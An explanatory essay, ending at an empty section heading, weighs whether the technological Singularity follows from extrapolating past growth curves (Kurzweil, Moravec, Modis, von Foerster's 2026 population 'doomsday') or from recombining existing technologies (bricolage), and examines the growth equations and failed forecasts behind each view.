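# Does the Singularity follow from past technological growth, or from recombining existing technologies?

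## What do "the Singularity" and the two accounts of its arrival mean?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for human affairs to continue as before. Most writers on the subject expect it to come from artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human intelligence, though some look to enhanced human brains or to technology in general. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described it in a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the term famous in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

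There are two competing accounts of how technology that powerful could arrive. On the trend-extrapolation account, technological progress continues along its past curve and produces transformative technology at a roughly predictable date. On the bricolage account, people create transformative technology by combining existing parts in new ways, so its timing depends on which parts are available. Whether either account leads to a Singularity depends on what the word means, and it has had several meanings.

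### Senses of "Singularity"

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "the Singularity": accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis of rising complexity, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, and infinite progress. Four of them matter for choosing between the two accounts.

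*Accelerating change* is the loosest meaning of "the Singularity". Technology improves faster now than it did a century ago, and it improved faster then than in the Middle Ages. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known version. Ulam's recollection of von Neumann also fits this meaning, since Vinge remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

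The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's argument doesn't depend on past technological growth, and would apply even after two centuries of stagnation if somebody then built the first such machine. It does require each round of improvement to be large enough. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) points out that if each gain is half the previous one, a machine can improve itself forever without getting past double its starting intelligence.

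Vinge's own sense of the term is a *limit of prediction*, a point where "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours would be driving events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrated the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who already played chess at its level. Vinge also accepted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence. He based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

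Some growth equations have a *finite-time singularity*, meaning that they give an infinite value at a definite date. Hardly anyone believes that real progress will become infinite, and Sandberg treats the infinity as a sign that the equation no longer applies at that point, like the infinities in theories of gravity. The equation may still describe the past and present well.

Sources disagree even about the word's origin. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, an origin that fits the formula. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside, and this fits Vinge's use of the word.

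Confusing these senses produces bad arguments. Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the limit of prediction support one another, but that the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. This contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict events past that arrival, and Good, whose intelligence explosion should push progress off the old curve. Sandberg adds that data on past rates of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit of prediction. A historical curve is directly relevant to acceleration and the choice of growth formula, but a separate argument is needed to get from there to Good's explosion.

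### Three growth curves

In the equations below, X is the growing quantity, t is time, and dX/dt is how fast X grows. X₀ is the starting value of X, g and r are constants that set the pace of growth, K is an upper limit, T is a date, and C is a constant determined by X₀.

| Growth | Equation | Solution | Doubling time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dX/dt = gX | X = X₀e^(gt) | Constant: (ln 2)/g | Finite at every date |
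| Hyperbolic | dX/dt = gX² | X = 1/(g(T − t)) | Halves at each doubling | Infinite at date T |
| S-curve (logistic) | dX/dt = rX(K − X) | X = K/(1 + Ce^(−rKt)) | Almost constant at first, then longer and longer | Levels off at K |

A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially. It increases about a thousandfold in twenty years and about a millionfold in forty. After a thousand years it is extremely large, but the next doubling still takes two years, and the quantity never reaches infinity.

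In hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes 32 years, the next 16, then 8, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 64 years. Walsh makes the same contrast with two functions, the exponential 2^t and the hyperbolic 1/(1 − t). Both equal 1 when t is 0. When t is 0.99, the exponential function is just under 2, while the hyperbolic function is 100. At t = 1, the hyperbolic function has no finite value.

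Sandberg's survey includes a general equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, that covers both cases. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the growth of further knowledge. Growth is exponential at φ = 1, and any value even slightly above 1 produces a finite-time singularity. At φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and X becomes infinite after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling.

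Shrinking doubling times are not enough by themselves to make X infinite at a finite date, though. Sandberg discusses two equations in which the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of X. If the rate is 1 + ln X, the solution is X = exp(e^t − 1), a "double exponential" that keeps speeding up but stays finite at every date. If the rate is 1 + (ln X)², the solution is X = exp(tan t), which goes to infinity as t approaches about 1.57. In noisy, incomplete data, two curves like these could look much the same for a long time.

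The S-curve causes the opposite problem, since its early part looks like exponential growth. A quantity at 1% of its limit takes only about 1.5% longer to double than it would under exponential growth. At a quarter of the limit, doubling takes almost 60% longer. Past half the limit, the quantity can't double again. Someone who sees only the early years is unlikely to spot the limit.

An exponential trend alone has no mathematical singularity. It has no special date either, because the curve has the same shape everywhere and the point where it seems to shoot upward depends on how the axes are drawn. Walsh similarly objects that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so claiming such growth means little until someone defends a scale. To get a Singularity from an exponential trend, one has to add something, usually a threshold such as human-level intelligence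 and a reason why crossing it changes everything.

### The trend-extrapolation account

Put as a series of claims, the account runs as follows.

1. Technological capability, by some measure such as computations per dollar, has followed a smooth and accelerating curve over a long period.
2. The curve outlasts particular technologies. When one method reaches its limits, another takes over.
3. A forecaster can therefore extend the curve and read off roughly when it will cross an important threshold.
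4. Crossing that threshold brings transformative technology, and in the boldest versions a Singularity.

Yudkowsky described the strong form of this view as the belief that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict "with fair precision" when new technologies will arrive. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil, for example, expects that by 2029 AI will do everything a human can, and that the Singularity will arrive by 2045.

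The step from claim 3 to claim 4 needs the most scrutiny, because computations per dollar measure how much computing a buyer gets for the money, not what people have managed to make computers do. A forecaster could predict to within a year when computing will reach a given price and still be wrong by decades about when machine intelligence will arrive.

### The bricolage account

*Bricolage* is a French word for odd jobs and do-it-yourself repairs. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss brought it into theory in *La Pensée sauvage* (1962), first published in English as *The Savage Mind*. He used the *bricoleur*, or handyman, to explain how mythical thought builds new structures out of old material. The handyman makes do with a finite, miscellaneous stock left over from earlier jobs. A block of oak might become a wedge or a pedestal. The engineer, by contrast, starts with a project and obtains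 the materials and tools it requires. The handyman takes up little of the book, but *Wild Thought*, in the London Review of Books, credits Lévi-Strauss with making "bricolage" a byword for resourceful improvisation.

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) compared evolution to a tinkerer who makes some kind of workable object out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. "To create is to recombine", he wrote. He cited Lévi-Strauss for the idea that none of the tinkerer's materials has a single fixed function. Jacob objected to comparing natural selection to an engineer, because an engineer foresees the product, works with purpose-made materials, and comes close to the best result that the technology of the time allows, whereas evolution has no plan and its products are full of imperfections.

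Jacob and Lévi-Strauss both contrasted bricolage with engineering, and neither offered it as a theory of technology. Jacob also warned that attempts to explain cultural or social change by natural selection were bound to fail, because the rules differ at each level. Inventors have aims, and they can order a part that nobody has made yet. Lévi-Strauss conceded that the engineer, too, has to start from the knowledge and technical means of the day, and that the difference was less absolute than it looked. The bricolage account of technology rests on that concession. An engineer may have a plan, but it has to use parts and methods that exist or can be made from existing ones.

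Innovation researchers have also used "bricolage" more narrowly, to mean learning from experience in the workshop as opposed to research in the laboratory. *Bricolage versus breakthrough* compares how wind turbines emerged in Denmark and in the United States, and stresses the steady accumulation of contributions from many different actors. *Changing the view of wind power development* disputes the usual account of Danish bricolage and argues that science-based research was decisive for long-term success. The general account has to be broader, since a laboratory also works with inherited instruments, theories and materials. If the Danish turbines owed their success to science, that counts against improvisation as a method, but it doesn't settle whether the science itself recombined earlier work.

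In its general form the account makes these claims.

1. A new technology consists mainly of existing components, joined in a new way. A component may be a device, a method or an idea.
2. Once it works, the new technology can itself serve as a component, so the stock of parts grows.
3. The stock at any moment limits what people can make next.
4. A transformative technology arrives when its last missing component exists and somebody puts the parts together. Its date depends on those events, and no overall curve of progress fixes it in advance.

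On this view, it is much easier to explain an invention afterwards than to predict it. Jacob made the same point about nature, where the properties of components can explain those of a whole system, but nobody can deduce the system from them. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation by combination, accepts that we can know very little about the exact form of future technology, but says these models offer some insight into its pace over very long periods.

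### How the accounts fit together

No single work appears to compare these two accounts under these names. Futurists and computer scientists wrote most of the literature on extending the trend, while the literature on recombination comes from anthropology, biology and the study of innovation.

*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), a mathematical paper, comes closest to connecting the two accounts. It starts from the economist Brian Arthur's idea that inventions arise by combination, connects it with biological tinkering, and works out what growth would result. Its simplest equation is dN/dt = μN^(1+z), where N is the number of inventions, μ is the rate at which inventions give rise to new ones, and z lies between 0 and 1. Growth is exponential at z = 0 and becomes hyperbolic, with a finite-time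 singularity, at z = 1, where any two inventions may combine. In another version, old inventions go out of use on a fixed time scale, and growth eventually slows to linear.

The two accounts partly answer different questions, one about the shape of the curve and the other about what produces it. One mechanism can therefore produce very different curves, and both accounts can be true. Inventors might do nothing except recombine existing parts, and the sum of their work might still follow a smooth exponential for a century. Sandberg defends simple growth models by pointing out that nobody objects to a population model for leaving out individual births.

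Either account can also be true without a Singularity. An exponential trend could continue for decades and make computing cheaper without causing a break in human affairs. Recombination could go on indefinitely at a steady pace, as it does in the model where old inventions drop out of use.

The two accounts disagree mainly about dates. Suppose a transformative technology needs five components, four of which exist. A forecaster who trusts the trend predicts a year from a performance curve. Someone who holds the bricolage account asks what the fifth component is and whether anyone knows how to make it. If several alternatives could fill that role, the lack of any one of them causes little delay, and the curve may give roughly the right year. If nothing else could, the other four components can keep improving for decades, and the curve can keep rising, without bringing the technology any closer.

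## How does the argument from the historical trend run, and where can it fail?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-developed version of the argument from the historical trend. Kurzweil (2001) presented it as a rule about evolution in general, with technology as the latest case. The argument has the following steps.

1. People use the products of one stage of technology to make the next, so technology speeds up its own progress.
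2. Each particular technology follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limit.
3. When one technology levels off, another takes over and starts an S-curve of its own.
4. The sequence as a whole therefore keeps growing exponentially or faster, even though every technology in it eventually stalls.
5. The physical limits on the whole sequence lie more than a century away.
6. Machine intelligence will therefore match human intelligence and continue past it.

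Kurzweil predicts that machines will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his forecast that people will by then have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

A supporter of the bricolage account could accept the first premise as it stands. In a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. So he too describes technology building on earlier technology. He differs from the bricolage account at premises 3 and 4, where he assumes that the next technology will arrive in time to keep the curve going.

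### Five kinds of computing hardware

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which plots the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He traces the line back to the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and follows it through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the last of these five technologies. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression had any visible effect on the curve.

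The growth was faster than exponential. By Kurzweil's figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's best example of one technology replacing another is the vacuum tube. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he describes how engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer maintain a vacuum. By then manufacturers were already selling transistors in portable radios. He thinks that as a technology matures, money typically goes into finding its replacement, which usually has a small market already. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

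He extended the curve to get dates. He estimated that the human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains by about 2049.

An error in the brain estimate has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. A detailed simulation of every neuron might need a thousand times more computing than a simulation of what each brain region does, but on Kurzweil's fitted formula, that moves the date only from about 2023 to about 2031. Fast exponential growth makes the forecast less sensitive to such errors, provided that the growth continues and a lack of computing is the obstacle.

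Some of the growth that Kurzweil projects after 2000 comes from a change in what he was counting. From 2000 onward, his figures assume a simpler type of calculation, the kind that neural networks use, which he reckoned to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation. He estimated that this change was worth about six years of progress.

### The feedback equations

The two main quantities in Kurzweil's mathematical model are V, the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Combining the two equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

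To match the shrinking doubling times, he adds N, the amount spent on computing, which grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now grows as dW/dt = c₂NV. The 2001 essay's final formula, V = a × (b^(ct))^(dt), is a slip, because it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t². Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but in his formula it rises only linearly. He repeated the argument at book length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book's mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has the correct solution, in which W is proportional to exp(k·e^(c₄t)), where c₄ is the growth rate of spending and k is a constant.

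Neither version reaches infinity. The appendix also lists equations that reach it, such as dW/dt = W², but Kurzweil rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was thinking of the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. He got the date 2045 by picking a level of machine intelligence that he considers large enough to change everything and finding the year his projection reaches it.

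Two years before the essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked through similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and showed how much depends on the assumptions.

| Model | Power from knowledge | Growth of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: computers add knowledge | V = c₁W | dW/dt = c₂V | Exponential |
| Kurzweil: spending grows too | V = c₁W | dW/dt = c₂NV | Double exponential |
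| Moravec: people work at a steady pace | V = e^W | dW/dt = 1 | Exponential |
| Moravec: computers do all the work | V = e^W | dW/dt = V | Infinite at a finite date |
| Moravec: both work, weaker gains | V = W² | dW/dt = V + 1 | Infinite at a finite date |

In Moravec's model, a constant number of human researchers produces a regular Moore's law without help from computers, because each discovery multiplies the effect of earlier ones. If the number of researchers grows exponentially instead, the model gives a double exponential, the trend Kurzweil finds in his data. His data are therefore consistent with computers having contributed nothing to their own improvement. This is roughly what happened in the first half of the twentieth century, if engineers were still working with pencils in the 1950s. A good fit to the past can't show that computers were helping to improve computers, and the future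 depends heavily on whether they were.

Kurzweil also called his assumption V = c₁W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If all innovations did so, power would grow as e^W and the model would reach infinity, a result he rejects. Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but the model still reached infinity when he weakened the assumption to V = W².

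None of these models accounts for discoveries getting harder to make. In Kurzweil's equations, c₂ is constant, so a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, as economists have found for Moore's law, growth can slow even while computers help with the research.

### Milestones and hindsight

Speed per dollar is easy to define, but technology as a whole has no agreed unit. Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. On the same assumption, the years from 2000 to 2026 should have contained about 73 years of progress at that rate, but it's hard to see what anyone could measure to check this.

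Lists of milestones substitute for the missing unit. The compiler of such a list chooses the most important events in the history of the universe, life and humanity, and measures the gaps between them. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, the forecaster Theodore Modis made the best-known list by combining twelve respected sources with his own selection. His "canonical milestones" start with the Milky Way and end with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, although Modis became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics.

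Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, examined this list of 27 events and Alexander Panov's list of 20 "biological phase transitions", which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Earlier researchers had found hyperbolic growth in both lists. If t is the calendar year, the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t) for the list of 27 and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's. The formulas become infinite in 2029 and 2027, respectively.

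In both cases, the wait for the next milestone is roughly half the time left before the final date. For the canonical list, the formula gives a wait of about 124 years in 1775 and 63 years in 1900, which roughly fits the industrial revolution, modern physics and the nuclear age. It also implies about five more milestones of that rank between 1995 and 2026, with one arriving every year and a half by the end. An enthusiast could probably name five, including the smartphone and AI that writes fluent text, but a sceptic could reject them all because no rule determines which developments qualify.

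The dates are also fragile. When Bellina and colleagues refitted the lists, they got about 2058, give or take 18 years, for the canonical milestones and 2016, give or take three years, for the other list. They attribute the second date, which has already passed, to where that series ends, and they describe such estimates as arbitrary. Part of the jump from 2029 to 2058 may come from a dating error. They count the canonical list back from 2020, which puts the invention of the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970, about twenty years late. If Modis counted back from 2000, as seems likely, their date becomes about 2038.

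Bellina and colleagues also note that real milestones arrive one at a time, and that a model with separate steps never reaches infinity at a finite date. Their stepwise version puts the next two canonical milestones at about 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the supposed singularity.

Hindsight alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a historian in 2000 remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones, and so picks one milestone from about 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago and so on. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before it, so the rate of milestones heads for infinity in 2000. A historian with the same habits in 1500 would have found the rate heading for infinity in 1500. The canonical list shows some signs of this bias. One entry combines the first complex cells with sex, photosynthesis and plate tectonics, while the internet and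 genome sequencing get an entry just 45 years after the previous one. The list draws on thirteen sources, which protects it against one person's taste but not against a bias they all share.

Stone tools plainly changed more slowly than computers, so the acceleration isn't an illusion. But we can't use a list of this kind to date the Singularity, or to tell real acceleration from the effect of the compiler remembering recent times better.

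In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann used his own family to argue that progress has slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics. Over those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, could name mainly information technology and the contraceptive pill from his own lifetime. His selection is no more objective than Kurzweil's, and readers quickly replied with long lists of things he had left out. The child mortality figure is better evidence because it is a measurement, though one statistic can't represent all of technology.

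### Modis and the S-curve

Modis reads his own milestones in nearly the opposite way to Kurzweil. He fitted an S-curve to them and, by Singularity Weblog's account, placed its peak around 1990. An S-curve changes fastest at its midpoint, so on this reading the world has already passed its period of fastest change, and important changes should become rarer. His general reason is that anything subject to competition eventually meets a natural limit.

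In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) also disputes the idea that one technology smoothly replaces another. He accepts that a new S-curve may start where an old one ends, but says that periods of slow growth lie between them, so the overall curve would resemble a staircase. A forecaster could be right about the average over a century and still miss a particular date by decades if it fell on one of the flat steps. Kurzweil noted this kind of levelling-off and renewed growth in two charts in his 2001 essay. Kurzweil has the stronger argument in one field, computing speed, where his 49 machines show no long pause.

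According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had conceded that the limits of matter and energy would become important within a couple of centuries, long after the Singularity he predicted.

Past data can't refute that reply, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. But once Kurzweil accepts that growth will eventually level off, his date depends on an estimate of where the limit lies. Physics sets only the most distant limit, and money or research effort could run short much sooner.

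Modis also has trouble predicting limits. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, but it was about 20 points too low even in a case that suits an S-curve, since a percentage can't go above 100. Predicting where technological growth as a whole will level off is far harder.

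In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis criticizes Kurzweil for neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of data and estimates of uncertainty. The criticism about uncertainty is fair, but it also applies to Modis's own peak in 1990, which he got from a fit to a few dozen events that he chose himself.

### From chips to other fields

Kurzweil claims that his law covers all of technology, and his best case outside computing is the Human Genome Project. When the project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed. The speed of reading DNA then doubled every year, and the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. Extrapolating the trend worked well here because the project needed faster DNA reading, and that was the quantity that was growing.

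Nordmann argues that this is rarely so. Chip makers adopted Moore's law as a plan and spent huge sums to keep to it, so the law was partly self-fulfilling. He sees no reason to extend its curve to biology or the study of the mind, where nobody has shown that a comparable law holds.

One of Nordmann's examples is the link between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute to a computer by thought, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Two measurements are too few to support such a forecast, since a straight line through them gives about 173 bits per minute in 2020, while constant percentage growth gives about 1.4 million. Nordmann's own objection is that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which faster electronics wouldn't change. Progress depended on learning how particular thoughts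 correspond to physical processes in the brain.

He makes a similar point about the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood. More measurements don't improve diagnoses unless biologists and physicians also learn what the measurements mean. Though he doesn't use the term, this is the bricolage account's objection that one component has improved enormously while others are still missing.

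Kurzweil has made the same kind of leap. In an essay from around 2001, reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), he noted that life expectancy had risen by a few days per year in the eighteenth century and a few weeks per year in the nineteenth, and was by then rising by over a hundred days per year. He expected that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. Life expectancy in rich countries has not come close to rising that fast.

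Intelligence is the most important case. Kurzweil agrees that it requires software as well as enough computing power. In 2001 he thought the most promising way to get that software was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design, and he expected brain scanning to improve exponentially too. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do this, and he answered that Moore's law would remove the obstacles. He has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029.

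Kurzweil's answer doesn't meet the objection, which was about missing knowledge, not computing power. But AI has advanced a long way since then without a copied brain, so his date may hold up better than his reasons for it. If it does, that will support using cheap computing as a guide to AI progress, but it will give much less support to his account of how the missing knowledge would arrive.

### Disagreements about history and about technology

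Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, argue that technical facts can't settle most of this dispute. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics. Both sides have to answer three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast technology, and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

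The first question is the most technical, although some sceptics, such as the philosopher John Searle, reject machine intelligence on philosophical grounds. Whether chip makers can find a successor to the flat silicon chip is also a technical question.

The second question is whether the historical record comes from one continuous process. Kurzweil applies his law from the Big Bang to the 2040s and treats that whole span as one process. Modis disagrees about the shape of the curve, but he too fits a single curve to the history of the universe. Fisher and Severini think the two are arguing about which model to use while sharing this doubtful assumption. If the long record doesn't come from one continuous process, fitting a curve to it more closely won't improve the forecast. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

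The third question combines the two. Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are problems in one area that hold back others. Progress accelerates if innovations outpace bottlenecks, continues steadily if they keep level, and stagnates if they fall behind. They say none of their three questions is open to scientific proof, which seems too strong for this one. Researchers can study how much effort an improvement takes, or how long an industry has waited for a part it lacked, even if the answers don't establish a law of history.

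The argument has a strong version, on which the transformation is inevitable, and a weak version, on which it is only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weak version, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. This version survives most of the objections above, because a forecaster who gives a probability can allow for a long pause or a missing discovery. But it lacks the precision that made Kurzweil's dates striking.

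### The step that carries the argument

Premises 1 and 2 describe how technology has developed so far, and the computing record supports them reasonably well. The inference to the future depends on premise 3, that a successor will arrive whenever an existing technology reaches its limit.

The evidence that a replacement will arrive in time is four replacements in the history of computing. This selection is favourable, because Kurzweil chose computing as his main case after it had kept growing for a century. A chart of human spaceflight would look very different. Nordmann recalls that he watched men walk on the moon and that little came of it. Kurzweil also argues that money flows into the search for a replacement, which explains why people look for one but doesn't guarantee that they will find one in time.

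For machine intelligence, the same premise has to hold for methods as well as chips. Somebody has to invent the missing methods, and a price curve can't show whether anyone is close. A forecaster defending the date therefore has to say what the next technology is and whether its parts exist. The bricolage account starts from these questions.

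## What became of earlier forecasts of infinite growth?

In 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois worked out when the human population would become infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. If people kept multiplying as they had for two thousand years, the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula was

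N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 64, and 179 billion divided by 64 gives 2.8 billion people, close to the real figure of about 3 billion. In 2025 there were only 1.87 years left, and the formula gives about 96 billion. The Greek news site Enikos quotes the researcher Ilya Nikitin, who compares this with a real population of 8.2 billion.

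The forecast date, a Friday the 13th in 2026, had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was not a serious prediction. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reads the choice of day as a joke. The argument behind the date was serious, though, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described the equations as earnest.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. This gives an S-curve, which works for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people were different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition would act like a single player in a game against nature, so more people would solve more problems, live better and multiply faster. In their equation, the growth rate of the population is proportional to N^(1/0.99),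 where N is the population, so doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before the date when the equation makes the population infinite.

The curve fitted the historical data well, with a typical error of 7%. The engineers estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But when extended backwards, the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

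"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" concluded that the optimists were right about food. Technology had kept up with population growth for a hundred generations and would probably keep up for another three. People's great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve but "be squeezed to death".

### How the population forecast failed

The curve tracked world population well for about thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many projections by demographers, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). World population fell below the curve only around 1993.

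| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The growth rate departed from the forecast more than a decade before total population did. The formula sets yearly growth at 99% divided by the number of years left, so growth had to reach 2.1% by 1980 and keep rising. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since halved. The mechanism had therefore stopped working by 1980 at the latest, while total population still seemed on course. By 2017 the formula required growth of 10% a year, almost five times the highest rate on record.

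The cause was a fall in births. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. A common explanation among economists is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. The 1960 argument had assumed that population would grow as people became better at solving problems. People did become better at solving problems, enough for food production to keep pace. But richer and better-educated people chose smaller families, so better technology no longer led to more people.

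Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half, and suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one possible means. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments pressed people to have fewer children, most forcefully in China, but the fall didn't require a worldwide control mechanism. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

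A good fit didn't show that the mechanism was right, either. Bellina and colleagues get the same equation as the coalition explanation, and so the same hyperbolic curve, by assuming that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people, which rises with the square of the population. That is hard to believe of families, because the number of couples rises only in proportion to the population. But we can't tell the two explanations apart from population figures alone.

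### Henry Adams and coal

The historian Henry Adams had predicted infinite growth half a century earlier. Fisher and Severini describe how in 1904 he based a "law of acceleration" for technology as a whole on the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought itself. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

That deadline has passed, and progress is still finite. The coal figures alone could never have supplied the deadline, because steady doubling never reaches infinity. Coal output was also a poor measure of technology, because it doesn't capture oil, nuclear power or the transistor. Von Foerster's forecast, by contrast, was about the same quantity he had measured, so its failure is easier to learn from.

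### Kremer's loop from people to ideas

Economists have since given the hyperbolic curve a firmer theoretical basis. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model in which population and technology drive each other.

1. Output depends on technology, A, and population, P, according to Y = A × P^α. Land is fixed and α is less than 1, so each extra person adds less than the one before.
2. Population rises or falls until income per person is at subsistence level, as Thomas Malthus argued. This makes P proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)).
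3. More people have more ideas, and an idea can serve everyone at once. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate of gP, where g is a constant.

Together these give a population growth rate of gP/(1 − α), which is again proportional to population. Kremer's model leads to the same equation as von Foerster's but specifies more precisely what the extra people contribute.

Economists write the general version as a growth rate proportional to X^B, where X is population or output. This is Sandberg's general equation with B = φ − 1, so any B above 0 makes X infinite at a finite date. Kremer used population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, just before fertility began its worldwide fall. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer got a B of 1.22.

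Kremer's second step describes most of history reasonably well, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence and new ways of growing food mainly produced more people. The step fails when income per person rises and families shrink, so his loop of ideas, output and people breaks at the same point as von Foerster's.

### Hanson's growth modes

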